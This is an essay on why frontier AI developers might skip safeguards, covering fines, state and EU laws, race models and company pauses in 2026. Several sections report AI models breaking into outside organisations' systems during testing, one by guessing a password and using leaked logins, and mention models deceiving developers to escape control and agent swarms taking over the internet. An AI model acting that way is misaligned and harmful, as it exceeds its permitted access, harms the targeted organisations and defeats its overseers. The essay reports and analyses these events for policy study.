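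Fines and damages also stop working when a disaster costs more than the company owns. Suppose the developer could raise $200 billion by selling everything, and skipping the test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most a thousandth of $200 billion, or $200 million. That is less than its gain, so it skips the test. If the disaster cost $10 trillion, the expected harm would be ten times as large, but the most the developer could expect to pay would still be $200 million.

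A government can avoid part of this problem by fining developers for omitting safeguards, before anything has gone wrong. Because some omissions go undetected, the fine would have to be $1 billion divided by q, the chance of detection, for the developer to take the full $1 billion of expected harm into account. That is about $7 billion if q is 14 percent, and $100 billion, or half of everything the developer owns, if q is 1 percent. The developer's assets therefore limit this kind of fine too when detection is very unlikely.

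### What outsiders can see

The chance of detection varies with the kind of safeguard. The table compares what outsiders can see directly with what they or the state learn through California's law on frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

| | What outsiders can see | What SB 53 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | The text, but not whether staff follow it | A duty to publish a policy and comply with it |
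| Released models | How the model behaves, but not which tests came first | A public summary of risk assessments and their results |
| Internal deployment | Almost nothing | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, sent to a state office |
| Training runs | Rough signs of scale, such as new data centres | No report on individual runs |
| Computing power spent on safety | Nothing | Nothing |

Researchers and customers can probe a released model for as long as it is on sale, so they will probably discover if its developer left out a misuse classifier. A skipped test leaves less evidence, because a harmless model behaves the same whether or not the developer tested it.

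*Internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, is even harder to observe. In summer 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, some of those organisations never noticed. If the target of an attack can miss it, a regulator with no access to the company has little chance of noticing a missing safeguard whose absence has not yet hurt anyone.

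California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain them, and only office staff with a specific need to know can read them. The state could learn of a danger from the summaries, but customers, investors and rival developers could not.

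A cut in computing power for safety research is probably the easiest change for a developer to hide, because data centres look the same from outside whether their chips run safety experiments or train the next model. Rivals' restraint can therefore be easiest to confirm in the wording of their policies, which matters least, while the secret changes that would bring the largest lead are the hardest to detect.

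### Conduct when the monitor is off

Many government monitors of airborne particles in the United States ran on only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance, so people could know when the air would be measured. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite measurements, which cover both. Between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The difference was larger when an area risked breaking the federal standard. Local authorities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped cause the difference.

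The average gap of 1.6 percent is small, so most polluters evidently did not rearrange their work around the calendar. But factories and drivers cannot switch off much of their pollution for a day, while a software company can change how it uses a model in minutes. The result is most relevant to audits that take place on a known date and examine only that moment. It is harder to prepare for an auditor who can read a year's records or who works in the building.

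### What the laws penalise

Four laws, either in force or enacted, set fines for developers that break safeguard requirements for the most capable models. The last column applies each law's fine to the developer that gains $250 million.

| Law | Largest fine | Start | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Fines from August 2026 | About 14% |
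| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Illinois' SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Even certainty is not enough |

The American fines could add up over many violations. In Illinois, a developer would have to pay the maximum fine for 84 violations before the total reached $250 million.

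The EU AI Act also comes closer to penalising the omission of safeguards itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these duties intentionally or through negligence, or that refuses to provide information or access to a model. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. If withdrawal cost the invented developer a fifth of its revenue for two months, it would lose $2 billion, slightly more than the largest fine. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and the power to fine these developers is so new that it is unclear how often the Commission will use it.

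California mostly penalises developers whose actions don't match their statements. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but the developer decides what to promise about each.

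A developer that expects enforcement has a reason to promise less. Suppose the laboratory with the untested model had promised to check whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons. Skipping the check would then break the law. If it had promised only to make the assessments it considered appropriate, skipping the check might be legal. The laboratory could also weaken its promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

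The law makes some omissions visible. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, although a statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable at the time. A laboratory that skipped the test would have to leave it out of the summary or lie about it.

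In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged the first breach. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of its framework. The case shows that whether a company has broken the law can depend on the wording of a document the company wrote. Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty, so a watchdog convinced of a breach can do no more than publish its case and complain.

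The duty to report incidents covers only "critical safety incidents", which generally involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means a single event that seriously harms more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer whose model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone could therefore have nothing to report, unless the model had also deceived the developer in this way.

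For incidents that must be reported, the states differ mainly in the deadline. California allows 15 days, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

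Under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

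An audit of this kind would make it much harder for a developer to ignore a promise unnoticed. The public still would not learn whether the promise was strict enough, because the auditor checks the developer against the law and the developer's own framework. Even if the auditor caught every violation, a $1 million fine would not outweigh a $250 million gain. Publishing the audit report might be a stronger deterrent. If a bad report cost the developer 1 percent of its yearly turnover, or $600 million, in lost customers, a 42 percent chance of such a report would be enough to deter it.

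### Audits without penalties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for audits but sets no fine for a bad result. President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

Each company agrees to four layers of oversight. It monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

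The accord's wording leaves the companies a good deal of freedom. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. PYMNTS adds that they do not have to publish their audit results, so customers may never learn of a bad result. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

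In the deterrence condition, the Accord may raise the chance that a missing safeguard is found, but the person who finds it works for the company or under contract with it, and the fine is zero. A board committee can still act on what it learns, and directors who have received a written warning may find it harder to ignore the danger. This would help most when a safeguard was omitted through carelessness, and less when the board itself had approved the omission to beat a rival.

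Gan applies the model of three racing laboratories to the Accord and finds that the Accord does not change their incentive to speed up. The audits cover safety work, but each laboratory can still choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A month's head start is worth as much as before, so each laboratory has the same reason to refuse a month's delay.

Gan also asks what would happen if audits pushed every laboratory to spend more on safety research.

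| Computing power for safety | Computing power racing laboratories use to improve AI | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

A fivefold increase in safety spending lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, a substantial gain for an agreement that does not limit speed. The laboratories lose part of this benefit by racing faster. If the audits made safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the benefit in the cases where Gan calculates the loss.

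The 25 percent row also shows a weakness in the model. A laboratory that uses 25 percent of its computing power for safety and 75 percent for capability has none left to serve customers. Gan's laboratories choose this split because the model ignores their income during the race. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less.

The model also separates safety work from speed more sharply than an audit would. If independent auditors at every company required a month-long test before each release, the tests would delay all six by a month. The Accord gives auditors no power to require such a test, and Gan acknowledges that the model does not cover how well the monitoring would work. But the example suggests that an audit standard could slow a race without explicitly limiting speed, if the standard took time to meet and every competitor had to meet it.

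### Evaluators and employees on the inside

An evaluator embedded in a company would see much more than one who audits it once a year. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading developers give independent outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow.

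With such access, an evaluator could learn how capable an unreleased model is, whether staff tested it before using it internally, and whether the monitoring runs as the company claims. If the company opened its computing records, the evaluator might also see how much computing power goes to safety research. Outsiders currently know least about these parts of development. A permanent presence also gives the company no gap between inspections in which to behave differently, and it could shorten the detection lag that undermines agreements between rivals.

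However, the arrangement depends on the company's consent. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press, in the article published by the Los Angeles Times, that auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided" and "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments. Others asked how independent the evaluators could be and who would set their standards. A company could keep a project from its evaluators or end the arrangement. Ending it would be visible, and rivals might treat it as a warning.

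Evaluators and large fines deter developers more together than either does alone. Suppose that a developer gains $250 million by omitting safeguards, and that an evaluator raises the chance of a penalty from 5 to 50 percent. If the fine is $1.8 billion, the expected penalty rises from $90 million to $900 million, far more than the developer gains. If the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty rises from $50,000 to $500,000, and the developer has no reason to change its decision. This example assumes that the evaluator is allowed to tell a regulator what it learns, which a contract with the developer could forbid.

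Employees can reveal things an evaluator would miss, such as a project that managers hid from the evaluator or an instruction to leave a worrying result out of a report. They may also know whether the company deliberately omitted a safeguard.

California protects a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53's safety rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. Officers and directors see these reports every quarter, but anyone accused in a report does not see that report.

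California's whistleblower rules expressly allow employees to sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to the retaliation, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Illinois' act and New York's RAISE Act both state that they create no private right to sue.

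The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not be covered. Older Californian law protects other staff who report violations, but a missing safeguard is not always a violation. These provisions also protect only reports to authorities and colleagues, not to newspapers or rival laboratories. The state may therefore learn that a developer has dropped a safeguard while competitors continue to hold back because they believe it is still in place.

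### When sanctions or weak rules backfire

A penalty can deter recklessness and still leave developers worse off. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) extends the team's model of developers who either follow every precaution or ignore them all. It adds a safe developer that punishes a reckless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it. The punishment slows the rival down, but it also slows the safe developer.

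In the short race described earlier, recklessness tends to spread unless the probability of disaster exceeds 78 percent, although developers would all earn more from safety above 33 percent. A sanction harsh enough to stop both the reckless developer and the punisher closes this gap when the prize is large. Measured as a share of the prize per step, a punisher gets 0.5 against another punisher and nothing against a reckless rival. The reckless developer now gets nothing against a punisher either, and 0.75(1 − p) against another reckless one, where p is the probability of disaster. Safety does better when

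0.5 > 0.75(1 − p),

which holds if p is above 33 percent.

A mild sanction achieves much less. Extending the same arithmetic shows that if punishment slows each developer by half the speed of a safe one, the reckless developer still finishes first but waits longer for its prize. Recklessness then tends to spread unless p is above about 71 percent, which is little improvement on 78 percent.

A sanction can also be too effective. If a punisher can stop a reckless rival with almost no harm to itself, it wins the prize whenever the two meet. Safe development then becomes dominant at every level of risk, including those below 33 percent at which developers would earn more by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They find that rewards, such as sharing knowledge or staff with safe developers, can encourage safety without this drawback because they speed development up.

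In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so regulation that is excessive for developers could still be too weak to protect the public. If a disaster also harmed outsiders, society would want precautions at risks well below 33 percent. A regulator would still have to avoid slowing down nearly harmless work, but the model does not determine the risk level below which precautions would not be worthwhile.

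Weak rules can also reduce safety by allowing one company to leave the work to another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for users such as hospitals or law firms. The developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

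In an invented example with this structure that covers only safety, each unit of safety in the final product earns $20 million, which the two companies split equally. Adding x units costs a company x² million dollars. Without regulation, each company adds 5 units, because any further unit would cost it more than its $10 million share of the earnings.

| Minimum level of safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
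|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $75 million | $75 million |
| 8 for the specialist's product | 0 | 8 | 8 | $80 million | $16 million |
| 10 for the developer's model, 20 for the specialist's product | 10 | 10 | 20 | $100 million | $100 million |

If a rule requires at least 8 units of safety in the specialist's product, the general-purpose developer can stop investing in safety. The specialist then has to reach 8 units by itself or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a small profit. The final product is less safe than it would have been with no rule. Laufer and colleagues find that a rule backfires in this way only when the minimum is at or below the level of safety the market would have produced anyway, and never when the rule applies only to the general-purpose developer.

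The last row shows how regulation can make both companies richer. Each would like to invest more if it could be sure the other would too, but without a rule, either could save money by leaving the investment to the other. The two minimums remove that option. The logic is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the companies are partners in a supply chain instead of rivals.

The three American laws apply to the developers of the most capable AI systems, so they avoid the form of regulation that backfires here. A government that regulated only how hospitals and banks use AI could see its rules backfire. The model also assumes that penalties are strict enough to make the companies comply and that the market rewards safety to some extent. A $1 million fine may be too small to make them comply, and the market may not reward a safeguard that mainly protects outsiders.

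### Why leading firms ask for rules

Some companies that these laws would bind have asked for more binding rules. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei's September essay called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

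One explanation is that a company can sincerely want a law requiring a test it would not run alone, because the law also binds its competitors. The developer in the example loses $250 million by running a month-long test alone, because its rival releases first. If the law makes the rival run the same test, the developer avoids most of that loss and bears only the cost of the test and a month's wait for revenue.

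A rule can also protect established companies from newcomers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $60 billion spends 0.03 percent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million spends 4 percent. Established firms may also help write the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful laboratories in one country agree on shared standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He particularly opposed exempting them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for such an exemption, or for legislation, before addressing safety.

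The existing state laws give some support to each explanation. California's legislature observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently. Requiring everyone to publish them changes little for the leaders and brings the others up to their level. That could be fair treatment or a convenient burden on competitors. However, the revenue threshold spares most newcomers the heaviest duties. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish a basic report and notify the state of critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an annual audit.

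Established companies may also want a federal law because it could replace stricter state laws. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A company could reasonably prefer one national standard to several state ones, but a national standard could also leave it with fewer obligations than it has now.

The details of a company's request are better evidence of its motives than the request itself. A company that mainly wants equal terms should accept fines large enough to deter it, inspections it does not control and exemptions for small competitors. One that wants protection from competition would prefer costly paperwork, licences that are hard for newcomers to get and standards written by existing developers. A company could want both, and a rule it supports for selfish reasons may still make its rivals run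 the test.

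## How people and AI companies have behaved under competition

The models describe developers that weigh what they gain by dropping a safeguard against what they lose. Evidence on whether people and companies behave this way comes from an experiment with online volunteers and from what AI companies have promised and done.

### A race between volunteers

The Anh Han, who helped build the simulated races between safe, reckless and conditionally safe developers, has also tested a race on people. He and Elias Fernández Domingos ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairing volunteers from Prolific, a website for online studies, as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a company forward one step, and an unsafe move took it forward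 1.5. A safe move earned 1 unit of experimental currency against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe move earned 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so races averaged between nine and ten rounds. The player who went furthest won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

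These rules give players a strong incentive to be a little reckless. The next table shows one player's expected earnings in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe round against a safe rival | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

Two players who never make an unsafe move tie and earn 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize, and the chance of a setback is only 10 percent even in the most dangerous version. If both players are unsafe throughout, each earns 7 in the most dangerous version.

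Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. They often chose the unsafe option, whatever the maximum risk. One of the paper's regressions implies that they did so roughly 60 percent of the time even when neither company was ahead and both had just chosen the safe option.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. Participants were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict how often they developed unsafely. The first prediction may have failed because the rules make a single unsafe round against a safe rival worth almost the same in both versions. The 10 percent version, which the researchers added later, produced more unsafe choices, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite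 direction.

The rival's last move predicted participants' choices better than the level of risk did. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. At those odds, someone who chose the unsafe option half of the time after a safe move would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one. Participants who opened with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

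Falling behind, which gives the paper its title, had a less consistent effect. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, though this result was barely statistically significant. After a participant's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe choices. Averaged over all situations, a player's position had no clear effect.

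Even the rival's influence may be smaller than it looks. Some pairs were probably more reckless than others throughout, which would make the two players' choices resemble each other even if neither responded to the other. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the main analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so a second experiment is needed to confirm the findings.

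The experiment cannot show that competition caused the recklessness, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone. The players also risked only their own earnings, which leaves out the externality in the argument's third premise. Unlike AI companies, they had no reputation, staff or regulator to worry about, and they could see every move their rival made. A company's board might be more careful than an online volunteer because it has more to lose, or less careful because other people would bear most of the damage. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that only people who enjoy risk will take risks in a race.

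### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have also made their safety policies depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models. From 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower those requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

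The incentive argument predicts clauses like these, since they apply its fifth premise. They might also restrain rivals, as the threat of a renewed race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they would not deter a rival that doubts the danger, and one such rival is enough to release everyone else from their commitments. OpenAI's promise to announce any change is valuable because outsiders would at least learn that it had dropped a safeguard.

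In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, the company would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader can take precautions and still win only if its lead is long. Amodei says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pledge to pause that depends on a significant lead may seldom apply.

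Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's personal blog, calls this a promise that "never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. The criticism is fair if Anthropic offers nothing else, but it would be less fair if the company also worked for a rule that bound its rivals, since a conditional promise can be the first step towards one.

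AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The average company earned about half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

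The incentive argument would predict that companies neglect security, because outsiders can hardly observe it. But Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security and no public account of it would also have scored zero.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

The incentive argument is harder to reconcile with what happened later in 2026, when several developers gave up time or revenue without being legally required to. Most of these decisions followed a series of break-ins by AI models during testing, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date of disclosure. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta followed on 5 August and Google on 18 September.

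OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and late that month it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. It described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

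The pauses after the break-ins are roughly what a self-interested company would do when detection and its own losses become more likely. Under the incentive argument, a developer whose rivals are rarely more than a few months behind would keep training, but the argument depends on outsiders being unlikely to notice a missing safeguard. This time Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced it. Once the break-in was public, another would have damaged trust in OpenAI far more and might have brought greater legal penalties. Agents that ignore their limits also endanger the company that runs them, so OpenAI would have borne a larger share of the harm than usual.

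The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the easiest to explain this way, because customers would have noticed a model that misled them. Staff may also have influenced the decision, which KTVU attributes to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If both statements are accurate, OpenAI held back without the confidence in its rivals' restraint that a player in an assurance game needs. Either the danger to itself was reason enough, or it cared about something besides its position in the race. OpenAI has not quantified the loss, so outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up.

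Google's conduct is closer to what the argument predicts. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed the break-ins about four months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Anthropic, by contrast, reviewed 141,000 test runs and published what it found. A company that cared only about penalties would not usually look for its own offences. However, Anthropic announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when journalists and regulators were likely to start asking every laboratory the same question, so coming forward may have been both honest and less damaging than waiting to be asked.

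Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, before any public break-in had pushed it towards caution. Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI released a model of nearly equal hacking ability in the meantime. Fear of liability could explain Anthropic's decision, since a crime committed with Mythos might have been traced to the company. So could a belief that holding back was right. An expectation that rivals would also hold back is a poor explanation, because Anthropic continued to withhold Mythos after OpenAI released its model.

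### The call for a slower pace

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced Amodei that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. The damage in July had been minor, but he urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

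Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act independently or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study with the extra time. Today's models show many of the problems researchers need to solve, and he believes one or two more years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and left the other two to collective action. The incentive argument would lead us to expect this division, because giving an evaluator a desk and a laptop takes little of a developer's time, while a company that limits its speed alone puts itself at a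 serious disadvantage.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support for pacing AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It proposes to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI also said it would rather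 never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

OpenAI will publish its own progress on perplexity, although the figures are commercially sensitive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would make the race safer, because rivals could see sooner whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it could make the race less safe, because a rival that learned it was close behind would have a reason to cut its safeguards. The first effect is likely to matter more if the companies have agreed on a pace, and the second if they have not.

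### A delay without an incident

Anthropic made a sacrifice alongside its proposal by delaying its next model's initial training by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei denying that any incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. A scare like OpenAI's in July therefore cannot be the direct explanation.

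Anthropic took other costly steps. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research.

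METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, WPXI reports. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old speed. But rivals that have sped up as much also gain more during those six weeks, so Anthropic loses more of its lead than it would have from the same delay a year ago.

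Self-interest could easily explain part of the delay. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve alignment, and Anthropic would have wanted to protect its weights from theft anyway.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion. The share offering could have led the company either to hurry or to take more care. Investors in a new stock want growth, which is a reason to train the next model as soon as possible. But a theft or a serious accident soon after the listing would have been disastrous, and the extra money gives Anthropic more to lose in a lawsuit.

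The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so at least part of the news was five weeks old.

Recruitment gives Anthropic another reason to hold back. Amodei (2026) describes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as part of a "race to the top". Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. If so, restraint offsets some of what a developer loses by holding back, and it can spread without a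 rule or a threat. This would weaken the argument's fifth premise, because one developer's restraint would change what the others do.

Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he does not name a practice that spread this way. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei concedes that a company does more to improve its rivals' practices when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. If rivals copy Anthropic's models faster than its safeguards, the race to the top could leave the world less safe.

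None of these motives excludes sincere concern, and they probably reinforced one another. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. An extension would be better evidence of conviction than the original six-week delay, particularly if a rival had released a stronger model by then.

### Whether the slowdown is strategic

Sceptics think the companies are protecting their own position. Tech Trenches stresses that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. In the sceptics' view, Anthropic postponed something customers could not see while still delivering everything that earned revenue that quarter. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before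 its shares began trading.

Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The difference between the two periods cannot show whether Anthropic is sincere or wants to protect its position. A sceptic can argue that Anthropic, which was at the top of the rankings in November, wants to stop rivals from overtaking it. But a sincere company would also request a longer wait for everyone than it adopted alone because, as in Gan's model, no company loses its place when all of them must wait.

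Amodei answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue and large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, though he admits mistakes. In September he complained that critics accuse the company of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture when it informs people about risks and calls for regulation. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The embedded evaluators are supposed to check the companies' claims, but according to thezvi, the laboratories have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

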